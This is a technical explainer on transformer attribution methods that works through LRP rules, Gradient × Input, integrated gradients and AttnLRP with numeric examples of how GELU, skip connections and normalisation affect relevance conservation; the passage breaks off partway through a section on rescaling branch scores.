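# Non-positive activation functions, skip connections and matrix multiplication as obstacles to explaining transformer models

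## What attribution methods assume, and how transformers differ

Attribution methods explain a single prediction of a neural network by scoring how much each input or internal unit contributed to a chosen output, such as an image classifier's score for "cat". Many of the best-known methods date from 2015 to 2017 and were designed for networks built from weighted sums followed by the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

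The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models and many vision models, contains operations that these methods handle poorly. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) named three: activation functions whose output can be negative, skip connections, and the matrix multiplication inside self-attention. Later work added layer normalisation.

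### The transformer block

A transformer operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and small patches in an image. Each token enters as a vector of $d$ numbers, and the vectors of a sequence form the rows of a matrix $X$. The model sends $X$ through a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

In the attention part, each attention head multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices to get queries, keys and values, and combines them:

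$$Q = XW_Q,\quad K = XW_K,\quad V = XW_V$$

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad O = AV$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of each query vector. Entry $(i,j)$ of $QK^\top$ is the inner product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key. Softmax exponentiates the entries of each row and divides them by their sum, so each row of $A$ holds positive attention weights that sum to one. Row $i$ of $O$ is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by row $i$ of $A$. A block runs several heads in parallel, concatenates their outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix.

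The feed-forward part treats each token separately:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\, g(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The original 2017 transformer used ReLU as the activation function $g$ (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*). Many later models use smoother functions such as GELU, $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, or SiLU, $z$ times the logistic sigmoid of $z$.

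Skip connections and normalisation join the two parts into a block:

$$X' = X + \mathrm{Attn}(N(X)),\qquad X'' = X' + \mathrm{FFN}(N(X'))$$

$$N(x)_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}}$$

A skip connection is the plain addition of $X$ or $X'$ in the first line. Each block only adds to what it received, so each token's vector is a running sum, called the residual stream. Layer normalisation, $N$, centres each token's vector and rescales it to unit variance, usually followed by a learned scale and shift. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The original design normalises after each addition instead of before each part, and some models still do.

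An ordinary layer multiplies its input by learned weights, which stay constant as the input varies. In $QK^\top$ and $AV$, both factors depend on the input. These products are bilinear, meaning they are linear in each factor when the other is held fixed.

### Attribution, relevance and conservation

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution of the prediction $F(x)$, relative to a baseline input $x'$, as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of input $x_i$. The baseline represents the absence of a signal, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each token's embedding.

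A second tradition starts from the output score and passes it backward. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the share of the score that a unit receives on the way its relevance, $R$. Their central requirement is conservation. The relevance that enters a layer from above must equal the relevance that leaves it below, so that

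$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

Over the whole network this property also has the name completeness. With a baseline, completeness means that the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

Conservation lets each relevance score be read as a fraction of the output, so a relevance of 2 out of an output of 10 is a fifth of the prediction. But it does very little to determine how relevance is distributed among the inputs. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) describes two absurd methods that both satisfy conservation. One assigns every pixel an equal share of the output, and the other assigns the whole output to the first pixel.

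### Relevance propagation through a ReLU neuron

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the family of methods that Bach and colleagues built on this requirement, with one redistribution rule per type of operation. Consider a layer that computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$ and outputs $g(z_j)$. The basic rule gives input $i$ the fraction of $R_j$ that its own term makes up in $z_j$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

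An input that feeds several neurons receives the sum of its shares. The formula omits the activation function $g$, so once $R_j$ is known, the split depends only on the terms inside the sum. Bach and colleagues defend this omission for increasing functions with $g(0) = 0$ and name ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent as examples.

When positive and negative terms nearly cancel, $z_j$ is close to zero and the shares become unboundedly large. The epsilon rule therefore adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator, with the sign of $z_j$:

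$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

This constant absorbs some relevance, and a very large one absorbs all of it. The positive-part rule avoids the leak by dropping the negative weights. With $w^+ = \max(0, w)$,

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\,R_j$$

The positive-part rule is a special case of a rule by Bach and colleagues that propagates the positive and negative terms separately, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that sum to one. It sets $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

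The rules give different scores even for a single neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2, and no bias. The weighted inputs are 6 and −2, so $z = 4$, and ReLU leaves it at 4. If the neuron is the whole network, the relevance to distribute is also 4. The basic rule assigns 6 to the first input and −2 to the second. The epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 1$, far larger than anyone would use in practice, assigns 4.8 and −1.6, for a total of 3.2; the stabiliser absorbs the other 0.8. The positive-part rule assigns 4 and 0. It is stable and conserves relevance exactly, but its scores don't show that the second input reduced the output.

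Biases also prevent the attributions from adding up to the output. With a bias of −1, the output falls to 3, but the basic rule still assigns 6 and −2 to the inputs, which sum to 4. The totals differ because no input receives the bias's contribution of −1. One can treat the bias as an extra input with the constant value one, or spread its contribution over the real inputs.

### Deep Taylor Decomposition

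Bach and colleagues had chosen their rules largely by heuristic. Montavon and colleagues supplied a derivation. Their method, Deep Taylor Decomposition, treats the relevance $R_j$ of each neuron as a function of the layer below and expands it to first order around a root point $\tilde{x}$, an input at which $R_j$ is zero. Input $i$ then receives

$$\frac{\partial R_j}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

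The scores depend on the choice of root. Montavon and colleagues use a separate rule for raw pixels, which can be negative. A layer that follows a ReLU receives only non-negative inputs, so its root should be non-negative too. They look for it along the line that lowers only the inputs with positive weights. For the bias-free neuron above, the second input stays at 1 and the first falls until $3x_1 - 2 = 0$, which gives the root (2/3, 1). The scores are $3 \times (2 - 2/3) = 4$ and $-2 \times 0 = 0$, the same as under the positive-part rule. The nearest root in any direction, which they propose for unrestricted inputs, would give scores of about 2.77 and 1.23, so the input that lowered the output would receive a positive score. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) stresses that the solution is not unique, because any point where the neuron's weighted sum is zero could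 serve as the root.

Montavon and colleagues prove that the positive-part rule conserves relevance and never gives a negative score, but the proof covers only networks with one hidden ReLU layer, biases of zero or below, and non-negative inputs. For deeper networks, they must assume a model of how relevance in an upper layer depends on the activations in the layer below.

### Gradient × Input

Gradient × Input multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it, $R(x_i) = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. It needs one backward pass and no special rules. For the neuron above the gradient is (3, −2) and the scores are 6 and −2, the same as under the basic LRP rule. This is no accident. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, use the chain rule to rewrite Gradient × Input as a rule for passing relevance through a layer with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$:

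$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

For an active ReLU neuron, the derivative is $w_{ij}$ and the output is $z_j$, so the formula reduces to the basic rule. The rewritten formula lets us check separately whether each layer conserves relevance, by comparing $\sum_i R(x_i)$ with $\sum_j R(y_j)$.

The method's weakness is that a gradient describes the function only near the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only input gets a score of zero, although increasing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

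### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as the remedy, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, which is correct. For the neuron with bias −1, integrated gradients from a zero baseline assigns 4.5 and −1.5, which sum to the true output of 3. Completeness holds by the fundamental theorem of calculus for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, including a transformer, so none of the obstacles listed by Chefer, Gur and Wolf prevents integrated gradients from satisfying it. However, each explanation takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, according to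 Sundararajan and colleagues, and the scores depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that for $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input a score of 1/2, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all the credit to $x_2$.

### A test by homogeneity

Methods that use a single backward pass have no such theorem behind them, and whether they conserve depends on the layers. For Gradient × Input there is a quick way to find out. Suppose that scaling a layer's input by any $t > 0$ scales its output by $t^k$, so that $y_j(tx) = t^k y_j(x)$. Such a function is homogeneous of degree $k$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and then setting $t = 1$ gives Euler's theorem:

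$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} = k\,y_j$$

Now multiply by $\partial f/\partial y_j$ and sum over $j$. By the chain rule the left side becomes the total relevance of the inputs, and the right side is $k$ times the total relevance of the outputs:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = k\sum_j R(y_j)$$

A layer of degree $k$ thus multiplies the total by $k$ on the way down. Only degree 1 conserves.

| Operation | Degree | Total relevance below the operation |
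|---|---|---|
| Linear map without bias | 1 | unchanged |
| Addition of two branches | 1 | unchanged |
| ReLU | 1 | unchanged |
| Product of two computed quantities | 2 | doubled |
| Normalisation, with $\epsilon = 0$ | 0 | zero |
| GELU, SiLU, softmax | none | varies with the input |

Chaining operations of degree 1 produces another function of degree 1, so Gradient × Input conserves relevance over an entire ReLU network, provided the network has no biases. Sarpong and Commey write that the method satisfies completeness only when $f$ is linear, but a bias-free ReLU network is a counterexample.

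For a product $y = uv$, each factor's score is $uv\,\partial f/\partial y$, the full relevance of $y$, so the two scores sum to twice that relevance. In self-attention, this happens at the product $AV$ when both the attention weights $A$ and the values $V$ count as inputs.

Normalisation, by contrast, makes the scores sum to zero. Doubling a vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, so a small step in the direction of the input has no effect on the output. Individual scores can still be nonzero. For example, if the vector (3, 4) is divided by its length, 5, and the output is the first coordinate of the result, 0.6, Gradient × Input assigns 0.384 to the first input and −0.384 to the second. For layer normalisation, where $\epsilon$ is small but positive, Ali and colleagues prove that the fraction of the total that survives is $1 - \mathrm{Var}(x)/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x))$. With a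 variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, that is about one part in 100,000.

GELU is not homogeneous of any degree. The ratio of relevance at its input to relevance at its output is $z\,g'(z)/g(z)$, which for ReLU is 1 at every positive $z$. For GELU the ratio is about 1.29 at $z = 1$ and about −0.53 at $z = -1$, and it is close to 1 only near $z = 0$ and for large positive $z$. One GELU layer can therefore inflate the relevance of some neurons and reverse the sign of the relevance of others.

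This matters in a transformer mainly because the factors differ between parallel paths. If a single constant multiplied every score in the network, the ranking of the inputs would not change. Relevance passing through the attention heads goes through products and a normalisation, while relevance on the parallel skip connection may go through neither. The method then misestimates how much relevance came through each path, and Ali and colleagues warn that the explanation may over- or underrepresent some heads. Passing the test does not prove that an explanation is good either, as the two absurd heatmaps of Montavon and colleagues show.

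### The list of three obstacles

In the conclusion of their paper, Chefer and colleagues explain why there was still little literature on interpreting transformers compared with convolutional image networks. They say methods built for other networks do not carry over to transformers, partly because of "non-positive activation functions", the many skip connections, and the matrix product in self-attention, which is hard to model. They exempt slower black-box methods, which only query the model.

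"Non-positive" is misleading here. In mathematics, a non-positive function never exceeds zero, and no transformer uses an activation function like that. The paper uses the term for functions such as GELU that "output both positive and negative values", unlike ReLU, whose output is never negative. GELU's lowest value is only about −0.17, near $z = -0.75$, and SiLU's is about −0.28, near $z = -1.28$. Both grow without bound on the positive side.

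Chefer and colleagues also write that LRP assumes ReLU activations and hence non-negative features. This is true of the positive-part rule and its derivation from a non-negative root point, but not of LRP as Bach and colleagues first presented it. They covered the hyperbolic tangent, which is negative for negative inputs, and tested the method on a digit classifier that used it. GELU still does not meet their conditions because, although it passes through zero at the origin, it is not increasing everywhere.

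Skip connections are an obstacle because of cancellation, even though addition is homogeneous of degree 1. When two branches have opposite signs, their sum can be far smaller than either, and their shares of it then become very large. Normalisation fails the homogeneity test most severely, but it is not one of the three listed obstacles. Ali and colleagues attribute the unreliability of gradient-based explanations to attention heads and layer normalisation. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, likewise include softmax, bilinear multiplication and layer normalisation among the functions for which the standard LRP rules are inadequate.

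### Ways to judge an attribution

Researchers cannot measure an input's true contribution, so they compare attribution methods indirectly. The simplest measure is the leave-one-out score, which is how much the output falls when one input is removed. Removal must be defined, for example as deleting a token or setting its embedding to zero. For the bias-free neuron, setting the first input to zero lowers the output from 4 to 0, and setting the second to zero raises it to 6. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 4 and −2, which sum to 2 rather than to the output of 4. The score can also miss the contribution of redundant inputs. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with both inputs at 1, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so both score zero.

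A perturbation test removes inputs in order of their attributed importance and measures how fast the model's output changes. Chefer and colleagues run it in both directions on images. If the attribution is good, accuracy should drop steeply when they mask the highest-scoring pixels first and stay high when they mask the lowest-scoring first. They summarise each run by the area under the accuracy curve between 10% and 90% of pixels removed, so a low area is good in the first direction and a high area in the second. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to such tests because an image with many masked pixels is unlike anything in the network's training data, and its score may fall for that reason alone. They turned to axioms because they could find no empirical test that separated these artefacts from faults in the model or the attribution method.

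One axiom for attribution methods is implementation invariance, which requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that without this axiom, the scores may carry information about the architecture. Gradients satisfy it because the chain rule gives the same derivative no matter how a network breaks the function into steps. Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP can violate it.

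Some rules can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. Let one network output $x_1$ directly, and let another compute $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2$ and output $h_1 - h_2$, which is also $x_1$. At the input (1, 1), the basic rule assigns 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$ in both networks. The positive-part rule does the same in the first network, but in the second it assigns all the relevance to $h_1$, which splits it equally between the inputs, so $x_2$ receives a half even though it has no effect on the output. Any method that attaches a hand-made rule to each operation can have this problem, including the LRP variants for transformers.

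## Activation functions that can output negative values

ReLU, GELU and SiLU all multiply their input $z$ by a gate, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on $z$. ReLU's gate is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. GELU's gate is $\Phi(z)$ and SiLU's is the logistic sigmoid of $z$, both of which increase gradually from 0 to 1. At $z = -1$ these gates equal 0.159 and 0.269, so GELU outputs −0.159 and SiLU outputs −0.269, while ReLU outputs 0.

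Activation functions that can output negative values, such as GELU, create two problems for attribution methods, and solving one does not necessarily solve the other. GELU's slope at a given point does not match its output there, so methods that rely on derivatives represent the activation itself inaccurately. The weight matrix after the activation also receives both positive and negative inputs, so propagation rules designed for non-negative inputs do not work properly.

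### The slope at a single point

In a network that consists of one GELU, the output at $z = -1$ is −0.159 and the derivative is −0.083, because GELU is still falling towards its minimum there. Gradient × Input multiplies −1 by −0.083 and gives the input a score of +0.083, which has the wrong sign. At $z = 1$ the sign is right, but the score is 1.083 for an output of 0.841. Near $z = -0.75$ the derivative is almost zero, so the input gets a score near zero even though the output, −0.17, is close to GELU's minimum.

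| $z$ | GELU($z$) | Derivative | Gradient × Input | GELU($z$)/$z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.046 | −0.085 | 0.170 | 0.023 |
| −1 | −0.159 | −0.083 | 0.083 | 0.159 |
| −0.75 | −0.170 | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.227 |
| −0.5 | −0.154 | 0.133 | −0.066 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 | 1.083 | 0.841 |
| 3 | 2.996 | 1.012 | 3.036 | 0.999 |

The product rule explains these errors. With $\varphi$ for the standard normal density,

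$$z\,g'(z) = z\,\Phi(z) + z^2\varphi(z) = g(z) + z^2\varphi(z)$$

The extra term is never negative, so the score is never below the output. The gap is largest near $z = \pm 1.41$, where it reaches 0.29. SiLU behaves the same way, with a maximum gap of about 0.44 near $z = \pm 2.4$. At $z = -1$, SiLU's output is −0.269 and its score is −0.072, so the sign is still right. At $z = -2$, the output is −0.238 but the score is positive, at 0.182.

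The excess comes from the intercept of the tangent line. Achtibat and colleagues write the linear approximation of any layer as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, which acts as a hidden bias. For GELU at $z = 1$, the tangent crosses the vertical axis at −0.242, and Gradient × Input omits this constant. ReLU has no such constant because both of its straight pieces lie on lines through the origin.

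Small errors, such as this excess of 0.29, can change which inputs appear to support the prediction, because a feed-forward layer contains thousands of neurons and the weights that follow multiply each neuron's error by a positive or negative number.

### The identity rule

AttnLRP doesn't use the derivative of the activation function at all. Its identity rule passes the relevance of the output unchanged to the input:

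$$R_{\text{in}} = R_{\text{out}}$$

Achtibat and colleagues argue that when a function has one input and one output, the input must receive all the relevance because there are no other inputs to share it. In the one-GELU network, this rule assigns −0.159 at $z = -1$ and 0.841 at $z = 1$. Bach and colleagues had defended ignoring the activation function only when it is increasing, and this rule extends that practice to GELU.

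Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that the identity rule is equivalent to a modified Gradient × Input. During the forward pass, one replaces $g(z)$ by $z \cdot c$, where $c = g(z)/z$, and tells the software to treat $c$ as a constant when it computes gradients. The output of the network stays the same. The derivative of the activation is now $c$, so the input's score is

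$$z\cdot c\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial g} = g(z)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial g} = R_{\text{out}}$$

The number $c$ is the secant slope, the slope of the line from the origin to the point $(z, g(z))$. For GELU it is $\Phi(z)$, and for SiLU it is the logistic sigmoid of $z$. These factors are the gates of the two functions, and the identity rule holds the gate at its current value and treats the rest of the neuron as linear. The gate is never negative, so the score can't have the opposite sign to the output. For ReLU, the secant slope equals the derivative at every $z$ except zero, where the derivative does not exist, so using one in place of the other has no effect.

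This also makes the rule easy to program. Arras and colleagues modified only the non-linear layers and left the rest to automatic differentiation. Their implementation of the whole AttnLRP method ran roughly 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original toolbox, which replaces the backward computation of every layer. Gated feed-forward layers such as SwiGLU need one more rule, because they multiply the activation's output by a second computed quantity.

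Integrated gradients leads to the same slope. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses it to divide the output of a feed-forward layer among the tokens whose information its input contains. Applying the activation to each token's contribution separately would not work, because the results do not add up to the activation of the total. For example, if two tokens contribute +0.4 and −0.5 to a neuron, GELU(0.4) + GELU(−0.5) is 0.108, but GELU of their sum, −0.1, is −0.046.

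Instead, Kobayashi and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the activation alone, with a baseline of zero. If the contributions $t_1, \dots, t_n$ sum to $z$, the score of $t_i$ is

$$t_i\int_0^1 g'(\alpha z)\,d\alpha = t_i\,\frac{g(z)-g(0)}{z} = t_i\,\frac{g(z)}{z}$$

The last step uses $g(0) = 0$. In the example, the slope is 0.460 and the scores are 0.184 and −0.230, which sum to the correct −0.046. Applying the identity rule and then the basic LRP rule gives the same scores. DecompX, a 2023 method by Modarressi and colleagues that carries each token's contribution forward through the network, also replaces the activation with a line through the origin.

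The condition $g(0) = 0$ also matters for stability. Achtibat and colleagues show that the identity rule can fail when a function has a nonzero output at zero, because relevance then reaches an input of zero and the next rule divides by that input. For example, if contributions of 0.401 and −0.400 give $z = 0.001$, the logistic sigmoid outputs about 0.5. The identity rule assigns all of this to $z$, and the basic rule then assigns about +200 and −200 to the two contributions. GELU's output near zero is about $z/2$, so dividing by $z$ leaves a factor of about one half.

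### What the secant slope leaves out

Conservation alone doesn't make the secant slope a good description of the neuron. For a GELU neuron with contributions of +1 and −2, $z = -1$ and the output is −0.159. The identity rule gives the contributions scores of +0.159 and −0.317. Gradient × Input gives −0.083 and +0.167, with both signs reversed.

The leave-one-out scores agree with neither method. Without the −2, the output would rise from −0.159 to 0.841, so the −2 scores −1. Without the +1, the neuron would receive −2 and output −0.046, so the +1 scores −0.113. The +1 lowers the output because GELU decreases between −2 and −1. The identity rule gives the +1 the wrong sign, as would any line through the origin with a positive slope, and Gradient × Input gives the −2 the wrong sign.

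The secant slope also depends on the choice of $z = 0$ as the starting point. Without its inputs, a neuron with a bias of −1 has $z = -1$ and outputs −0.159. If the inputs contribute a total of +2, $z$ becomes 1 and the output becomes 0.841, so the inputs have raised the output by exactly 1. The secant slope instead attributes 1.683 to the inputs and −0.841 to the bias. These also sum to the correct output, but they measure the change from $z = 0$ rather than from the neuron's value without inputs. Integrated gradients with a baseline of $z = -1$ would use a slope of 0.5 and attribute a total of 1 to the inputs.

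These single-neuron examples show that the identity rule is a convention with a clear meaning, and that its advantages over the derivative are conservation and consistent signs. They don't show which method better describes a whole network.

### Inputs of both signs

The second difficulty appears in the linear layer after the activation. The positive-part rule keeps only the positive weights, which works when the inputs are non-negative because the remaining terms are then non-negative too. If the inputs are 0.8 and −0.15 and the weights are 0.5 and 2, the terms are 0.4 and −0.3. Both weights are positive, so the rule keeps both terms and divides by their sum, 0.1. The resulting shares are 4 and −3, so the rule no longer provides the stability that motivated it.

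For ReLU networks, Chefer and colleagues write the rule with the positive part of the inputs as well as the weights. That would remove the second input here and restore stability, but it would also remove the input if its weight were −2. The product would then be +0.3, which is support for the neuron. For functions such as GELU they therefore select terms by the sign of the product:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i':\,x_{i'}w_{i'j}\ge 0} x_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j \quad\text{if } x_i w_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad R_{i\leftarrow j}=0 \text{ otherwise}$$

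With the weight of −2, the terms 0.4 and 0.3 receive shares of 4/7 and 3/7.

This rule would still be needed if models went back to ReLU. Layer normalisation centres each token's vector, so the layers that take its output usually receive both positive and negative numbers, whatever the activation function. ReLU guarantees non-negative inputs only for the second matrix of the feed-forward block.

The rule's weakness shows in neurons whose terms add up to a negative number. With a ReLU, such a neuron outputs zero and has no relevance to distribute, but with a GELU its output is negative and it can carry relevance. For the earlier neuron with contributions of +0.4 and −0.5, the basic rule (the epsilon rule without its stabiliser) assigns shares of $0.4/(-0.1) = -4$ and $-0.5/(-0.1) = +5$, while the positive-products rule assigns 1 and 0.

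Both pairs of shares sum to one, so both rules conserve relevance. But if this neuron is the whole network, its relevance is −0.046, and the positive-products rule assigns all of it to the +0.4 and none to the −0.5. The rule therefore attributes the negative output to the input that pushed the output up, rather than to the one that made it negative.

Even conservation can fail when no contribution is positive. If the contributions are −0.4 and −0.5, for example, GELU outputs −0.166, but there is nothing to receive the relevance. Arras and colleagues implement a closely related rule, which also counts a positive bias in the denominator. When the denominator is zero, they pass nothing down from the neuron, so its relevance disappears. This does no harm in a ReLU network, because the neuron's output is zero anyway.

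After a GELU, the basic rule's shares of −4 and +5 are less unstable than they look, because the neuron's relevance shrinks along with $z$. Each final score is the contribution times the gate times the gradient from above. Arras and colleagues point out that their modified Gradient × Input needs no division for linear layers and hence no stabiliser. However, the method still produces large relevance scores of opposite signs. The absolute values of the two scores, 0.184 and −0.230, add up to 0.414, nine times the size of the output they explain.

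### The gamma rule

The gamma rule reduces these opposing scores without removing them altogether. Write $t_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ for the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$, with $t^+ = \max(0, t)$ and $t^- = \min(0, t)$. Achtibat and colleagues use the following version, with a parameter $\gamma > 0$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \begin{cases}\dfrac{t_{ij}+\gamma t_{ij}^+}{z_j+\gamma\sum_k t_{kj}^+}\,R_j & \text{if } z_j>0\\[2ex] \dfrac{t_{ij}+\gamma t_{ij}^-}{z_j+\gamma\sum_k t_{kj}^-}\,R_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

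The rule gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's total. At $\gamma = 0$ it is the basic rule. As $\gamma$ grows, it approaches the positive-products rule for neurons with a positive total, while neurons with a negative total pass more of their relevance to their negative contributions.

The table applies the rules to the contributions +0.4 and −0.5. The last two columns multiply the shares by the neuron's relevance of −0.046.

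| Rule | Share of +0.4 | Share of −0.5 | Score of +0.4 | Score of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −4 | 5 | 0.184 | −0.230 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | −0.67 | 1.67 | 0.031 | −0.077 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 10$ | −0.08 | 1.08 | 0.004 | −0.050 |
| Gamma, $\gamma \to \infty$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.046 |
| Positive products | 1 | 0 | −0.046 | 0 |

The bottom two rows are exact opposites. With a very large $\gamma$, the contribution that made the output negative receives all the relevance, which is easier to defend than giving it none.

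The effect on noise follows from the sizes of the shares. Let $S$ be the combined size of the contributions that agree with the neuron's sign, and $O$ the combined size of those that oppose it. The absolute values of the shares then sum to

$$\frac{(1+\gamma)S+O}{(1+\gamma)S-O}$$

In the example, $S = 0.5$ and $O = 0.4$, so the sum is 9 under the basic rule, 2.3 at $\gamma = 1$ and 1.2 at $\gamma = 10$. These factors can multiply across layers, so two layers of neurons like this one could inflate the total size of the scores by a factor of up to 81 under the basic rule and up to about 5.4 at $\gamma = 1$. The true figure is usually lower because scores of opposite sign partly cancel when they are added at the same input.

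Achtibat and colleagues attribute the noisy heatmaps of vision transformers to gradient shattering, in which the gradients of a deep network become noisy. The gamma rule counteracts this by damping the contributions that oppose a neuron's total. In language models, they found that attributions were sparse and had no visible noise, and they hypothesize that the discrete nature of text may make these models more robust. They therefore apply the gamma rule only in vision transformers, to the convolutional layers and the feed-forward linear layers, and use the epsilon rule for all other linear layers.

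Reducing the noise this way also suppresses opposing evidence. At $\gamma = 10$, the contribution of +0.4 scores only 0.004, although removing it would change the neuron's output from −0.046 to −0.154. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that $\gamma$ also needs tuning for each model and dataset. Arras and colleagues object to integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, because users typically have no correct explanation to tune the settings against. The same objection applies to $\gamma$. Arras and colleagues consider the lack of such a parameter an advantage of the rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

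### Implementations that skipped the activation

According to Arras and colleagues, the early LRP implementations for transformers, published in 2022 by Ali and colleagues and by Eberle and colleagues, applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks. They left out the feed-forward blocks, including the activation function. The first implementation for a complete transformer that Arras and colleagues know of appeared in 2023, in a paper by Eberle and colleagues on contrastive explanations.

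If code based on Gradient × Input leaves an activation unmodified, it still passes scores backward through the activation's ordinary derivative, so the errors in the first table of this section would apply. A method can therefore treat the attention blocks carefully and still lose conservation in the feed-forward part. Kobayashi and colleagues report that this part holds about two-thirds of the layer parameters in typical models such as BERT and GPT.

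Arras and colleagues do not measure how much the omission changed the explanations, which would require a comparison where only the rule for the activation differs. Their benchmark includes ALTI-Logit, a method that credits each feed-forward block with its direct contribution to the output but doesn't trace that contribution further back. ALTI-Logit gave the most accurate token scores on GPT-2 by two of their four measures, but by none of them on Llama 3. It also differs from LRP in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the feed-forward blocks, but it does show that a method can do well on some models without propagating relevance through them.

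Kobayashi and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the feed-forward network matters. For 992 passages from Wikipedia, they computed how strongly each token contributed to each other token's vector, before and after the feed-forward network in every layer. They measured the change as one minus the rank correlation between the two sets of contributions. The change averaged 0.21 across layers for BERT-base and 0.15 for GPT-2. In BERT-base, changes were relatively large in the third layer and the ninth to eleventh layers.

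The changes also followed recognisable linguistic patterns. In the first layer of GPT-2, the feed-forward network strengthened the links between pieces of the same word, such as "stud" and "ies" or "begin" and "ning". An explanation that stops before the feed-forward network would leave this out. However, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the surrounding skip connections and normalisation layers weaken the effect, so the change over a whole layer can be smaller than these averages suggest. Their measurements also rely on the secant slope and describe contributions within one layer rather than to the model's final prediction.

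## Skip connections and the cancellation between branches

Let $u$ be a block's input and $v$ its output, so that the skip connection gives $y = u + v$. Chefer and colleagues prove directly that this addition conserves relevance, in line with the homogeneity test. The basic rule gives each branch its share of the sum, one coordinate at a time:

$$R^u_i = \frac{u_i}{u_i+v_i}\,R_i,\qquad R^v_i = \frac{v_i}{u_i+v_i}\,R_i$$

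The two shares always add up to one, but both become huge when the branches nearly cancel.

Chefer and colleagues illustrate this cancellation with exponentials. If each exponential equals 100, then $u = (100, 100)$, $v = (-99, -99)$ and the relevance to distribute is $(1, 1)$. Since $u + v = (1, 1)$, each coordinate of $u$ receives 100 and each coordinate of $v$ receives −99. The branch totals, 200 and −198, add up to the correct 2, but their absolute values add up to 398, which is 199 times the total relevance being distributed.

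These scores aren't necessarily wrong. If everything after the addition were linear, removing $u$ would lower each coordinate's contribution from 1 to −99, and removing $v$ would raise it to 100, so the leave-one-out scores would also be 100 and −99. But later steps have to split these large numbers further, and a 1% error in one of them is as large as the coordinate's whole relevance.

Chefer and colleagues link the instability to activation functions with negative outputs. Using ReLU instead would not remove it, because the attention and feed-forward parts both end in a weight matrix, whose output can be positive or negative.

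### Rescaling the two branches

Their remedy is to rescale the raw scores. Write $U$ and $V$ for the totals of the raw scores in the two branches, and $T$ for the total relevance that arrives from above. The normalised scores are

$$\bar R^u_i = R^u_i\cdot\frac{|U|}{|U|+|V|}\cdot\frac{T}{U},\qquad \bar R^v_i = R^v_i\cdot\frac{|V|}{|U|+|V|}\cdot\frac{T}{V}$$

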